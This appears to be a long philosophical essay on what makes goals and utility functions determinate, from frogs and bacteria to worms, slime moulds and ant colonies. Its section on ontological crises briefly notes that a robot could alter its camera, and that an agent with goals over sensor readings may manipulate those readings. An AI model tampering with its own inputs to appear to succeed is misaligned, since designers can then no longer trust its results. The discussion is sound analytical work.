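A theory of content explains what makes an inner state about one thing rather than another. The simplest theory is that a state is about whatever causes it, but this leaves no room for mistakes, because anything that triggered the frog's snap would count as part of what the state was about. Teleological theories instead appeal to the state's function. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* gives the usual definition of a trait's function, which is the effect that explains why natural selection favoured the trait in the recent past. For example, the function of salivary glands is to secrete saliva. This definition allows for mistakes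 because a trait can fail to do what selection favoured it for.

Fred Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, where a state indicates a condition if the condition always holds when the state occurs in the right surroundings. His example was a kind of ocean bacterium that lives where there is no oxygen. Tiny magnets inside it point towards magnetic north, which steers it down into oxygen-free sediment. If somebody holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium can follow it upwards and die. This is a mistake if the internal magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske thought the bacterium's evolution did not settle which function they had.

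In 1986 Dretske suggested that only a creature that can learn has definite content. If it can always learn new ways to detect the same distant thing, its state is about that thing and not about any fixed list of nearby signals. Barry Loewer objected that a creature stops learning when it dies, at which point the list is complete. Dretske later dropped learning as a condition for having content at all. The condition would have implied that nothing determines what the utility function of a system with fixed categories is about.

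Ruth Millikan works out what a state means by looking at the system that uses it. The frog's prey-catching system uses a visual signal to feed the frog, and this system helped the frog's ancestors survive only when there was food where they snapped. Millikan concludes that the signal means "frog food". It doesn't matter if most snaps missed or caught pellets, as long as the signal coincided with food often enough to be useful.

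One objection is that this makes the content too specific. Ancestral frogs also benefited only when the fly carried no deadly infection and no crow was nearby, so perhaps the signal means "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Paul Pietroski made another objection with an invented species, the kimu. A mutation makes them enjoy the sight of red, so they climb a hill each morning to see the sunrise or some red flowers. This keeps them away from snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and selection favours the mutation for that reason alone. Millikan accepts that the kimu's inner state then means "fewer snorfs this way". But the kimu may never have seen a snorf, and they would walk towards a red flag planted among snorfs.

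Karen Neander's theory fits the kimu better. She thinks a perceptual state is about whatever the system was selected to respond to. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement. It has never responded to nutritional value, so it can't have been selected to do so. Its signal therefore means something like "small, dark, moving thing". The system also responds to light at the retina, but Neander excludes this because the system responds to the object by responding to the light, not the other way round.

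Jerry Fodor thought that natural selection could not settle whether a frog's target is flies or small, dark, moving things. If all the small, dark, moving things in a pond were flies, a frog that snapped at one would do just as well as a frog that snapped at the other. Defenders of teleological theories reply that selection depends on causes. A heart always thumps when it pumps, but selection favoured hearts because they pump. That reply rules out thumping as the heart's function, but it doesn't settle the frog's case, because the frog got fed by detecting small, dark, moving things, so both played a part in the same causal chain.

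Millikan and Neander each add a rule for choosing one link in this chain. Neander's choice is better for predicting the frog's behavior, because a utility function over small, dark, moving things predicts that it will snap at pellets, whereas a function over food needs a separate account of the frog's errors. Millikan's choice, food, explains why snapping benefited frogs. An observer who wants only an as-if attribution can use whichever suits the task, but anyone who claims that the frog itself values food needs a reason to prefer Millikan's rule.

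### Goals in a faulty model of the world

Writing a machine's utility function explicitly might not avoid the frog's ambiguity, because engineers have to write it in terms of the machine's model of the world, and that model may be wrong. Wei Dai's robot, for example, has a utility function about blue cells in a grid that doesn't exist.

In the comments on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, one person pointed out that the robot could reduce the blue in its grid by shooting things or by altering its camera. Both work equally well unless its utility function includes a term for the grid's accuracy. Another commenter thought the question of what the robot really wants mattered to nobody, including the robot. He argued that people can consider such a question and defer to a wiser version of themselves, but the robot has no part that could do this. A third imagined a robot that gives thoughtful answers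 about wanting a wiser version of itself to decide, then goes back to shooting blue things. Its speech and its shooting would suggest different utility functions, so its answers would be a poor guide to what the laser is for.

The problem becomes practical if the machine can improve its model. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) says an agent faces an ontological crisis when it replaces its ontology (its model of what exists) and its goal is then no longer well defined. For example, an agent's goal might be to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not fundamental objects, its utility function may no longer apply to anything.

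Let O₀ be the old model and O₁ the new one, and let U assign a utility to each state of O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ from states of O₁ to states of O₀. The utility of a new state s is U(φ(s)), or the probability-weighted average of U if φ maps s to several old states with different probabilities. He also constructs a map from O₀ to O₁. A good pair of maps lets each model predict the other's sensor readings and results of actions as accurately as possible.

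His example is a corridor that an agent believes has four cells. The agent can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. A computer search for φ found several solutions. The best of ten runs matched the old ends to the new ends, matched the second and fourth new cells to the two old middle cells, and split the new middle cell almost equally between those two. The translated utility function gives 1 to the right end and 0 everywhere else, as one would hope.

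The result is less clear if the agent instead wants to be in the third of the four cells. De Blanc's map then gives the fourth of the five cells a utility of 1, the middle cell about 0.5, and the others 0. But the original goal could have meant "one step from the right end", which would give the middle cell 0, or "two steps from the left end", which would give it 1. Both describe the same cell in the old corridor, just as "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing" may pick out the same objects in a pond, but neither supports a value of about 0.5 for the middle cell in the new one.

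De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He considers avoiding the problem by defining utility over what the agent perceives, since the possible sensor readings stay the same when the agent's model changes. He rejects this because designers care about the outside world, and an agent with a goal about its sensor readings may manipulate those readings.

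Dai later argued in *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012) that people have the same problem. He imagined a robot that collects loose change around a house until a prankster replaces its model of everyday objects with one based on particle physics. Its utility function can't process input in this new form, so the robot crashes. People also think in terms of themselves, other people and inanimate matter, and treat pain as a label attached to a person. Dai suggested that people avoid crashing by keeping this model and using physics only when they need to.

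A commenter replied that a person's values already apply to the real world, because one process turns the world into a mental map, another turns the map into a value judgment, and together they turn the world into a value judgment. The step function g(c(s)) works the same way for a discretising system whose categories have a ranking. It is well defined, and no discovery about physics can change it. But it gives a pellet the same utility as a fly, and a blue world seen through a yellow filter the same utility as a world with no blue, so misclassification counts as success.

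To call any of these a mistake, we need a standard that the category map can fail to meet. That standard can come from the robot's makers or from the frog's evolutionary history. An odd consequence is that two physically identical creatures can have states with different contents if their histories differ. Most teleological theorists accept this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If an engineer built an exact copy of a frog to clear pellets off a pond, the copy would be correct to snap at pellets, while the original would be making a mistake each time.

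### Purpose as feedback

If a system's purpose depended only on how it works now, its history would not matter. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed an account of this kind in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), one of the founding papers of cybernetics. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the system reaches a definite relation to some other object or event. In the most important cases, such as a torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship, signals from the goal correct the system's course as it moves. They did not count a clock as purposeful, even though people make clocks for a purpose, because it does not move towards any particular final condition.

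Their paper also discusses the frog's strike at a fly. They thought the strike was too fast for signals from the fly to correct it midway. In their terms, it is purposeful but does not use feedback during the movement.

Richard Taylor objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the definition covers too much. Almost everything ends up in some definite relation to something else, so an observer could find a final condition for a clock or a falling stone. He also objected that it covers too little, because people can look for things that don't exist. A man searching his pockets for matches has a purpose even if there are no matches in the room, but then no signals from matches can guide his hand. Taylor thought purposes require a desire for something and a belief about how to get it.

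The torpedo shows why the missing object is a problem for utility functions as well. Suppose the ship drops a decoy that makes the same noise, and the torpedo follows it. Feedback from the decoy corrects the torpedo's course as accurately as feedback from a ship would, so on the feedback account the torpedo has reached its goal. Following the decoy is a mistake only relative to the navy's purpose. On the feedback account, the torpedo's own goal is therefore about a source of noise, and only the navy has a purpose that is about ships.

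The same choice does not quite arise for the frog, because natural selection has no purposes. A trackpad's function may depend on what its designer intended, so its purpose derives from the designer's. Teleological theorists can't say this about organisms without circularity, since they want to explain how anything came to have purposes at all. For them, the frog's history explains why its states are about food or small moving things, but the goal doesn't belong to anyone else.

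Selection favoured frogs that left more surviving offspring. The frog's visual signal may be about food, but neither Millikan nor Neander thinks it is about offspring. So even if selection determines what the frog's utility function is about, the frog need not have the external objective, more surviving offspring, as its own goal.

### Selection as a principal

In economists' principal-agent model, a principal, such as an employer, delegates a task to an agent, such as a worker, whose goals differ from the principal's. In the standard version, the principal can't observe everything the agent does or change what the agent wants, so it offers incentives. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, contrast this with building an artificial agent, where the principal gives the agent its goals. They think the two problems are more alike than they seem, since programmers have to work around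 the limits of their software and parents try to instil goals in their children.

In several biological models, natural selection plays the role of a principal that chooses an agent's goals. The principal's objective is fitness, and the agent's utility function is whatever inner reward would lead the agent to produce the most fitness. This is a way to calculate what selection would favour and doesn't imply that selection wants anything.

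Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels explained in *Information, Evolution and Utility* (2006) why it may be better for an agent to value useful intermediate things, such as food, than to care directly about fitness. If an animal understood perfectly how its actions affected its number of descendants, it would need no other goal. But it knows little about these causes and may not live long enough to learn them. Selection has in effect tested them over many generations, so it can favour animals that value the useful intermediate things.

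Suppose a trip to a berry patch reduces an animal's expected number of offspring by 0.1 because of predators, while each berry raises it by 0.02. With ten berries in sight, the trip gains 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. An animal that cared only about offspring but thought each berry added 0.005 would expect to lose 0.05, so it would stay at home. An animal with an inner reward of 0.02 for each berry, set by selection, and a penalty of 0.1 for the danger would count the ten berries and go. If it counted only three, it would stay at home, which is right because the trip would lose 0.04.

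Samuelson and Swinkels were especially interested in why an option's appeal can depend on tempting alternatives that nobody chooses. They argued that selection could favour this dependence when an agent processes information imperfectly. The best inner utility function may therefore not be a simple ranking of foods, even if the external objective is a single number.

Luis Rayo and Gary Becker's model in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007) produced the step-like utility function mentioned earlier in connection with just-noticeable differences. In the model, the inner reward is happiness, which can range only from 0 to 1. Small differences in expected happiness go unnoticed, so selection favours a happiness function that makes the differences between nearby options as large as possible where the choice matters.

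Imagine an animal that can forage in several patches. The best patch yields an average of 5 units of food a day, and each patch's daily yield has a standard deviation of 1. The animal can't notice differences in expected happiness smaller than 0.1. If happiness rises evenly from 0 at no food to 1 at 10 units, each unit adds 0.1, so the animal notices that a patch is worse than the best only if that patch yields at least one unit less on average.

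Now suppose happiness jumps from 0 to 1 at 5 units. The best patch reaches 5 units half the time, so its expected happiness is 0.5. A patch that averages 4.7 reaches 5 units only about 38% of the time. The difference is about 0.12, which the animal can detect. If the step were at 7 units, even the best patch would produce happiness only 2% of the time, and the animal couldn't tell it from any worse one. The step should therefore be close to the best average yield the animal can achieve.

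If a better season raises that yield to 8 units, the step has to move to 8. The best patch then gives an expected happiness of 0.5, as before, so the animal eats 60% more but is on average no happier. Measuring its inner reward would show which patch it preferred on a given day, but not whether this season was better for it than the last. In this model, happiness differs from fitness because this uses a limited scale efficiently.

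Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto applied similar reasoning to learning machines in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They start with a fitness function F, which scores an agent's whole history h, and a set of possible reward functions. A learning agent A receives one of them, r, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. The best reward function is

r* = argmax over r of E[F(h)], where h is the history of agent A when it learns from r,

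averaged over the environments the agent might face. The agent never receives F itself.

In one simulation, the agent lived in a small grid with two boxes it could open. Fitness depended only on eating, but in one version food did not appear in the boxes until the second half of the agent's life. The best reward functions rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. An agent with such a reward function practised opening the boxes while they were empty, so it could eat as soon as food appeared. In another simulation, the agent could not eat while it was thirsty, and the best reward function rewarded relief from thirst, although fitness depended only on relief from hunger.

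An observer who knew only an agent's fitness function would think the agent was making a mistake when it opened empty boxes, even though it was doing well by its own reward function. The reward is the agent's own in the sense that it is a value signal inside the agent, wherever it came from. Similarly, a person's taste for sugar is still theirs even if natural selection explains why they have it.

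These models assume that an agent has an inner reward, but some systems that only sort stimuli, such as thermostats, have none. The models also assume that selection favours a single quantity for the whole organism, but biologists know of cases where it does not.

### One organism, several interests

Samir Okasha examines that assumption in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). He distinguishes treating natural selection as an agent that chooses among organisms from treating an evolved organism as an agent with its own goals. He thinks the second can be useful, because an organism's traits often look like means to an end. But the organism must have what he calls unity of purpose. Its traits must have evolved to contribute to one overall goal, which biologists usually take to be its fitness. If some traits evolved to work against others, there is no single goal to attribute to the whole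 organism.

Conflict between genes in one organism is the main test. Most animals have two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and each copy normally has an equal chance of getting into a sperm or an egg. When the chances are equal, a gene can gain only by helping the whole animal have more offspring, so selection favours traits that work together. Some genes have a better than equal chance of being passed on. In fruit flies, a group of genes called Segregation Distorter disables most of the sperm that do not carry it, and can be inherited by more than 95% of a male's offspring.

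Suppose a male without the distorter's effect would have ten offspring, five of which would carry the distorter. With the effect, he has only eight, but 95% of them carry the distorter. That is 7.6 copies on average, a gain of 2.6. An ordinary gene on another chromosome still gets into half of the offspring, so its expected number of copies falls from five to four. Selection therefore favours distorters that disable the sperm, and also favours other genes that prevent this. The same fly can have traits that evolved for each purpose.

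Okasha still allows that organisms can be agents. Conflicts like this are unusual, and genes elsewhere in the genome often evolve to suppress them. Organisms vary in how unified their purposes are, and calling one an agent becomes less apt as the conflict spreads.

Unity of purpose is also a weaker requirement than being a unified agent with a part that applies one ranking. A plant has no part that makes decisions, but its roots and leaves can still have evolved to serve the same end. Unity of purpose doesn't guarantee consistent choices either, because hunger and fear can pull an animal in opposite directions although both evolved to keep it alive. Consistent choices also don't require unity of purpose. The distorter could cut a fly's fertility without affecting how the fly ranks sugar and yeast, so an observer could still fit a utility function to its food choices.

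Some genetic conflicts do concern what an animal should choose. In mammals, certain genes are active only if they came from the father, and others only if they came from the mother. Suppose an infant can demand extra milk. Doing so raises its own expected number of offspring by the equivalent of 0.1 of a sibling, but its mother then has, on average, 0.3 fewer later offspring by a different father. A later sibling would inherit nothing from the infant's father, so a gene from him gains from the demand. A gene from the mother has a one in two chance of being in the sibling, so it gains 0.1 and loses 0.15. Selection therefore favours opposite rankings of the two options, depending on which parent the active gene came from. An observer can still fit a utility function to what the infant does, but natural selection does not supply a single objective for judging which choice was the mistake.

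## Do organisms and colonies without a central decider choose consistently?

An observer can fit a utility function to an animal's choices without knowing what natural selection favoured, but only if those choices are consistent enough. Biologists have tested for this consistency in a worm with 302 neurons, a slime mould with no neurons, and ant colonies in which no ant is in charge.

### A test with two budgets

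Economists test whether shoppers' choices are consistent with the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Suppose a shopper spends $8 on fruit on each of two days. On Monday, apples cost $1 and oranges cost $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 3 oranges. On Tuesday, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 3 apples and 2 oranges.

If more fruit is always better, these purchases conflict. On Monday, $8 would also have bought 4 apples and 2 oranges, which is Tuesday's basket plus an apple. The shopper passed that up for Monday's basket, so the shopper must prefer Monday's basket to Tuesday's. But on Tuesday, $8 would also have bought 2 apples and 4 oranges, which is Monday's basket plus an orange, so by the same reasoning the shopper must prefer Tuesday's basket to Monday's.

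GARP rules out conflicts like this one, including those that run through a longer chain of baskets. A shopper's purchases satisfy GARP exactly when they fit some utility function that increases with the amount of each good. A constant function doesn't qualify because it doesn't increase, and the copying function doesn't qualify because utility can depend only on the fruit in the basket, not on the day or the prices.

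Even so, a shopper who chose at random would pass this test eight times in nine. The two baskets conflict only if the shopper spends less than a third of the money on apples on Monday, when they are cheap, and less than a third on oranges on Tuesday. If the shopper picks each day's share at random, the chance of both is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Adding budgets usually makes the test harder, but we can't learn much from a pass without knowing how often random choice would pass the same test.

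A shopper who always spent half the money on each fruit would pass GARP at any prices, because those purchases maximise the number of apples multiplied by the number of oranges. More generally, a shopper choosing between two goods can't break GARP if the share spent on apples never rises when apples become relatively more expensive. In our example, the shopper could break GARP only by spending less than a third of the money on apples on Monday and more than two thirds on Tuesday, when apples cost more.

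### Worms choosing between bacteria

In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) applied GARP to a microscopic roundworm. They offered each worm two species of bacteria, one of which makes worms grow slightly faster. A vacuum clamp held the worm at the border between two streams of liquid, one for each food, and left its head free to swing between them. Electrodes recorded each pump, a contraction of the throat that swallows a little of whichever stream the head is in.

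In this experiment, pumps take the place of money. A worm can't use the same pump in both streams, and each pump collects more bacteria in a denser stream, so a given amount of denser food takes fewer pumps. If a worm makes a share f of its pumps in the better food, at density d_H, and the rest in the worse food, at density d_M, it eats amounts proportional to f × d_H and (1 − f) × d_M. The experimenters could therefore dilute the streams to change how many pumps a given amount of each food took, which is the equivalent of its price.

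Katzen and colleagues tested 203 worms on seven pairs of food densities. Of these worms, 104 had spent about a day with both foods beforehand. Each worm fed for 12 minutes at a single pair of densities, and each combination of densities and training had 6 to 28 worms. The average choices in both groups satisfied the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). The researchers also simulated 100 million data sets with the sampling error they had measured, and none violated GARP.

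However, they calculated that random choices would pass with these seven budgets 87% of the time. They therefore turned to 11 budgets that researchers have used with people, which random choices would pass only 6% of the time. They fitted a curve to the data from the first experiment and used it to predict what worms would choose with the new budgets, but did not test worms on them. The predicted choices passed at least 98% of the time.

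This prediction adds little evidence, because the fitted curve rises throughout. The worms made a larger share of their pumps in a food as its relative density increased, and Katzen and colleagues prove that any chooser with such a curve satisfies GARP on every set of budgets. The same reasoning applies to the shopper whose share of spending on apples never rises when apples get more expensive. So the result depends on the strength of the evidence that the curve rises.

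That evidence is strong. Both groups of worms favoured the better food when the two foods were equally dense, but made most of their pumps in the worse one when the better food was dilute enough. A worm that ignored the food and swung its head evenly from side to side would also pass GARP, like the shopper who spends half on each fruit, but its share of pumps in each food would not change with the densities.

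The experiment is also limited because no worm faced more than one budget. GARP tests whether one chooser's decisions fit together, but here it was applied to an average over many worms. If one worm in ten behaved like our inconsistent shopper, the average could easily hide it. The experiment therefore supports treating a typical worm as if it had a utility function, but it doesn't show that any particular worm is consistent.

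As an as-if attribution, it is fairly detailed. Katzen and colleagues fitted a function that economists often use for human consumers:

U = (β q_H^ρ + (1 − β) q_M^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here q_H and q_M are the amounts eaten of the better and worse food, β is the weight on the better food, and ρ measures how readily one food substitutes for the other. At ρ = 1 the foods are perfect substitutes, and a maximiser would almost always eat just one. The worms ate both, and the fitted function predicted the mixture well at each pair of densities. Both β and ρ were higher for worms with experience of both foods.

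The external objective of the worms' behaviour is less clear. Worms grow at a rate of 0.50 per day on the better food and 0.43 on the worse, so the worse food should be better for growth once it is about 16% denser. A worm that maximised growth, total food or the amount of better food would stay in one stream nearly all the time. Katzen and colleagues conclude that the worms probably don't maximise fitness, at least through food alone. The worms might benefit from variety or from checking for something better on the other side, or they might be unable to reverse a head swing quickly.

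The same team looked for a value signal in AWC, a pair of sensory neurons that helps worms steer towards food. AWC's activity did not track the utility of the mixture eaten, the worm's preference for the better food, or any other measure of value they tried. It was strongest when the two foods were about equally dense. AWC is one of 12 pairs of neurons that respond to food, so a value signal could exist elsewhere.

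The worm may choose consistently without any neuron that adds up the utility of a meal. It pumps at about the same rate in both foods, so its preference depends on how long its head stays on each side. Katzen and colleagues suggest that some sensory neurons cut a head swing short when the food gets worse, and others extend it when the food gets better. If the combined effect increases steadily with the difference between the foods, the worm's choices will satisfy GARP.

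*C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* (December 2025) proposes an even simpler mechanism for another economic pattern. Worms devalued food that was hard to eat, much as economic models predict, and the study attributes this to how often they left each patch of food. Suppose a worm has a 10% chance per minute of leaving an easy patch and a 30% chance of leaving a hard one, and always moves from one to the other. Over a long period it leaves each patch equally often, so it spends three quarters of its time in the easy one. If each leaving rate depends only on the patch the worm is in, ranking any number of patches by these rates can't produce a cycle, and the worm never has to compare two patches.

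Other experiments have found worms less consistent. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019) reports a robust cycle in worms' preferences among three odours. The worms were genetically identical and raised under the same conditions, and the cycle did not come from pooling worms with different rankings. The study traces the cycle to single sensory neurons in which one odour alters the response to another without an equal effect in return.

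This can produce a cycle. Suppose odours A, B and C each pull the worm with a strength of 2 when presented alone. If A halves the response to B, B halves the response to C, and C halves the response to A, then A beats B by 2 to 1, B beats C, and C beats A. No utility function over the three odours fits these choices, even though one fits the worm's choices between amounts of two foods. The light-seeking machine described earlier avoided cycles because its two pulls were independent, whereas the pull of each odour here depends on which other odour is present.

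### A slime mould and a third food

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell that spreads over a surface and connects food sources with tubes. It has no brain, but it reliably chooses the better of two options when they differ in one attribute, such as temperature or the concentration of food. A 2023 review, *Thoughts from the forest floor*, points out that most of these choices need only movement towards or away from a stimulus.

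The review describes one exception, in which a slime mould connected two foods by the shorter of two routes. Its choice seemed to depend on the ratio between the routes' lengths, not the absolute difference. If it cannot detect ratios below a certain size, its preferences form a semiorder of the kind Luce described. The utility of a route would be minus the logarithm of its length, and the just-noticeable difference in utility would be constant.

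Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, tested whether slime moulds have transitive preferences and whether a third food changes their preference between two others. The preferences were transitive. But when starved slime moulds had a choice between a food they liked and one they liked less, adding a third that they liked even less made them choose the first much more often, according to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*

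Unlike a cycle, this inconsistency still fits a utility function that only ranks the foods, because the favourite food stayed the favourite. The result counts against a stronger hypothesis, that each food has a fixed strength and the organism chooses foods in proportion to their strengths. If the strengths are 6 and 3, the organism chooses the first food two thirds of the time. Adding a third food should never raise that share, because the new food takes some of the choices from both of the others. A third food with a strength of 1 should lower it to 60%.

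Latty and Beekman's results therefore give some support to an as-if attribution over pairs of foods, but not to a signal that gives each food a value independent of the others. Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, also concluded that slime moulds compare the relative quality of options. They used a two-armed bandit problem, in which a chooser has to learn which of two options gives more reward while choosing between them. The slime mould also combined information from repeated samples.

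Preferences that depend on the other options needn't be bad for an animal. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an individual that maximises its rate of food gain can violate transitivity and can change its preference between two options when a third appears. This can happen because the foods on offer now are a clue to which foods will be available soon.

A hypothetical animal has three minutes to feed. A nut gives it 6 units of energy and takes all three minutes to open, while a berry gives it 3 units and takes one minute. If there is only one berry, the animal should take the nut. A bitter leaf, which is never worth eating, grows only where berries are plentiful, so when the leaf is present, the animal should eat three berries and gain 9 units. The leaf's presence reverses the choice between nut and berry, although the animal's external objective is always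 to gain as much energy as possible. Inconsistent choices can therefore rule out a utility function over foods without ruling out an external objective.

### Colonies and lone ants

*Temnothorax* ants live in small cavities, and biologists can make a colony move by taking the roof off its nest. Scouts look for a new site, and those that accept one lead nestmates there one at a time. Once enough ants (a quorum) have gathered at a site, they start carrying the rest of the colony to it. These ants prefer nests with dark interiors and small entrances, so an experimenter can make them trade one feature against the other.

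Two such nests allow a test like the one with the slime mould. Nest A is darker, nest B has a smaller entrance, and a third nest, the decoy, is as dark as A but has a wider entrance. The decoy is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B, so it may lead a chooser that compares nests with each other to favour A, just as decoys often sway people choosing between products. Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, found that decoys did not change colonies' preferences.

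*Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2011) compared whole colonies with ants that had to choose a nest alone. Decoys influenced the lone ants but not the colonies. Pratt's explanation, in Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, is that most ants in a colony know about only one of the nests. An ant that has visited only nest A can't compare it with a decoy.

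More options can also overload a lone ant. *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals* (Sasaki and Pratt, 2012) found that lone ants were more likely than colonies to choose worse when they had more nests to choose from. *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues, 2013) found that colonies did better than lone ants when the difference between nests was hard to detect, but worse when it was easy.

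In *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, the same research group (Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik, 2018) tested 90 colonies and 92 individual ants against two models of how they choose. In the first model, the chooser weighs the options against each other, so choosing between two takes longer than accepting one. In the second, the chooser assesses the options in parallel and acts as soon as one reaches a set standard. The individual ants matched the first model, and the colonies matched the second.

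The evidence for a consistent as-if ranking is therefore stronger for the colony than for a single ant, even though the colony has no central brain. The difference appears to arise because a lone ant assesses several nests itself, and one nest can affect how it assesses another. In a colony, different ants make most of these assessments.

Colonies still compare nests, in a sense. Pratt (2005), in *Behavioral mechanisms of collective nest-site choice by the ant Temnothorax curvispinosus*, found that colonies rejected a mediocre nest when it was paired with a good one but accepted the same design when it was paired with a worse one. A colony that accepted every nest above a fixed standard would treat the mediocre nest the same way each time. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (January 2026) found that the features that differed between nests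 affected how accurately colonies chose, but not how long they took. The paper describes colony preferences as the product of interactions among ants, many of which may know only one option.

### Many thresholds, one ranking

A colony could rank nests by the proportion of ants that would accept each one, even if each ant only sorted nests into "good enough" and "not good enough". Suppose each ant has a threshold t and accepts a nest of quality q if q is greater than t. The proportion that would accept the nest, F(q), is then the proportion of ants with thresholds below q. F(q) can take many values even though each ant gives only a yes or a no.

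Suppose ten ants have thresholds of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10, and the colony finds nests with qualities of 3.5, 6.5 and 8.5.

| Ants' thresholds | Nest of quality 3.5 | Nest of quality 6.5 | Nest of quality 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 4 to 6 | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| 7 and 8 | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| 9 and 10 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Share accepting, F(q) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

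The colony's acceptance rates rank all three nests, but no ant distinguishes all three. The ranking must be transitive because each nest gets a single number that doesn't depend on the other nests. It also avoids the voting cycles that can arise when members of a group rank options differently, because these ants agree on which nests are better and disagree only about how good a nest must be to accept it.

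The colony's acceptance rates rise in the same steps as the utility function of a single organism with ten internal thresholds, so choices alone can't show whether the thresholds belong to one organism or ten. If all ten ants had a threshold of 5, the colony would be no more discriminating than one ant.

To see how acceptance rates produce a choice, suppose the colony finds only the nests of quality 3.5 and 6.5, and each ant searches until it finds one it accepts. The three least demanding ants take whichever nest they find first. If they are equally likely to find either, an average of 1.5 choose each. The next three ants accept only the better nest, and the other four accept neither. The better nest therefore gets 4.5 ants on average and the other gets 1.5, a difference due entirely to the three ants whose thresholds lie between the two qualities.

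In *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) asked whether a rule like this could explain how real colonies choose. The ants in their computer model do not remember or compare nests. Each ant has a threshold drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and judges quality with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. On average, an ant visiting the poor nest, whose quality is set at 4, accepts it with a probability of 0.24, and an ant visiting the good nest, set at 6, accepts it with a probability of 0.76.

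The model reproduced results that biologists had interpreted as evidence that ants compare nests. In an earlier experiment with a good and a poor nest at equal distances, 79% of active ants visited both, and 92% of the ants that switched between nests then recruited for the good one. In the model, the figures were 85% and 98%. Its ants seem to compare the nests because they usually reject the poor one, keep searching, and accept the good one when they find it.

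In studies that offered only one new nest, biologists had also found that ants took longer to start recruiting if the nest was poor, as if they were hesitating. In the model, an ant that rejects the only nest available keeps searching and finds the same nest again. With the acceptance probabilities above, it needs about four visits on average to accept the poor nest and 1.3 to accept the good one. The apparent hesitation disappears when both nests are present, because most ants that reject the poor nest soon find the good one.

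Robinson and colleagues also ran a new experiment with 752 radio-tagged ants in six colonies. Each colony could choose between one good nest and two poor ones. If ants compare nests, an ant that visits the good nest and then a poor one should tend to go back to the good one. Only 20 ants made these visits before their colony reached a quorum, and 11 went back to the good nest while 9 went to the other poor one. The split is nearly even, but the sample is small. If each ant had a 70% chance of going back to the good nest, there would still be about a one in nine chance that 11 or fewer of the 20 did so.

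Another test used the 13 ants that led a nestmate to a new site. The eight that had found the good nest first typically recruited without visiting another, while the five that had found a poor nest first typically visited two. Ants that sample several nests before choosing the best should not show this difference. But Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that ants might compare each new nest with their memory of earlier ones, because a model with that rule gave almost the same results. They also chose the thresholds and nest qualities in their model arbitrarily and assumed that the nests differed greatly in quality.

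*How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* (2014) reports a later, more direct test of the role of comparison, in which preventing individual ants from comparing nests did not make colonies choose less accurately or more slowly. Colonies can therefore choose between nests without individual comparison, even if some ants compare nests when they get the chance.

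The ten-ant example also assumes that thresholds vary between ants. If every ant had a threshold of 5 and made large enough random errors, the average acceptance rates would still be 0.24 and 0.76. Each ant would then have its own graded ranking, because it would accept better nests more often. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence*, a 2023 review, describes evidence for real variation from O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues, who found that workers differ in how long they stay in a potential nest. *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds* (Masuda, O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues, 2015) models how colonies choose by combining differing thresholds with a quorum.

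Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, found that colonies of another species, *Myrmica kotokui*, preferred the better of two options, and that their workers' response thresholds varied between the values of those options. They were interested in this mechanism partly because a neuron, like an ant in the model, can respond only yes or no. In their account, more units respond yes to the best option than to any other, so a majority decision selects it.

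### What breaks the ranking

Each nest has a fixed F(q) only if the ants' thresholds stay fixed. Suppose every ant lowers its threshold by 2 after seeing a very bad nest. In our example, five ants instead of three would then accept the nest of quality 3.5, and eight instead of six would accept the nest of quality 6.5, so the better nest would still be ahead. As with moving thresholds in one organism, a general shift changes the strength of the colony's preferences but not their order.

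Ants' ranking of nests can change if they judge nests on several features and change how much weight they give each one. Suppose one nest scores 8 for darkness and 4 for its entrance, while another scores 5 and 8. With equal weights, the second nest has the higher average, 6.5 to 6. If darkness counts twice as much as the entrance, the first has the higher average, about 6.7 to 6.

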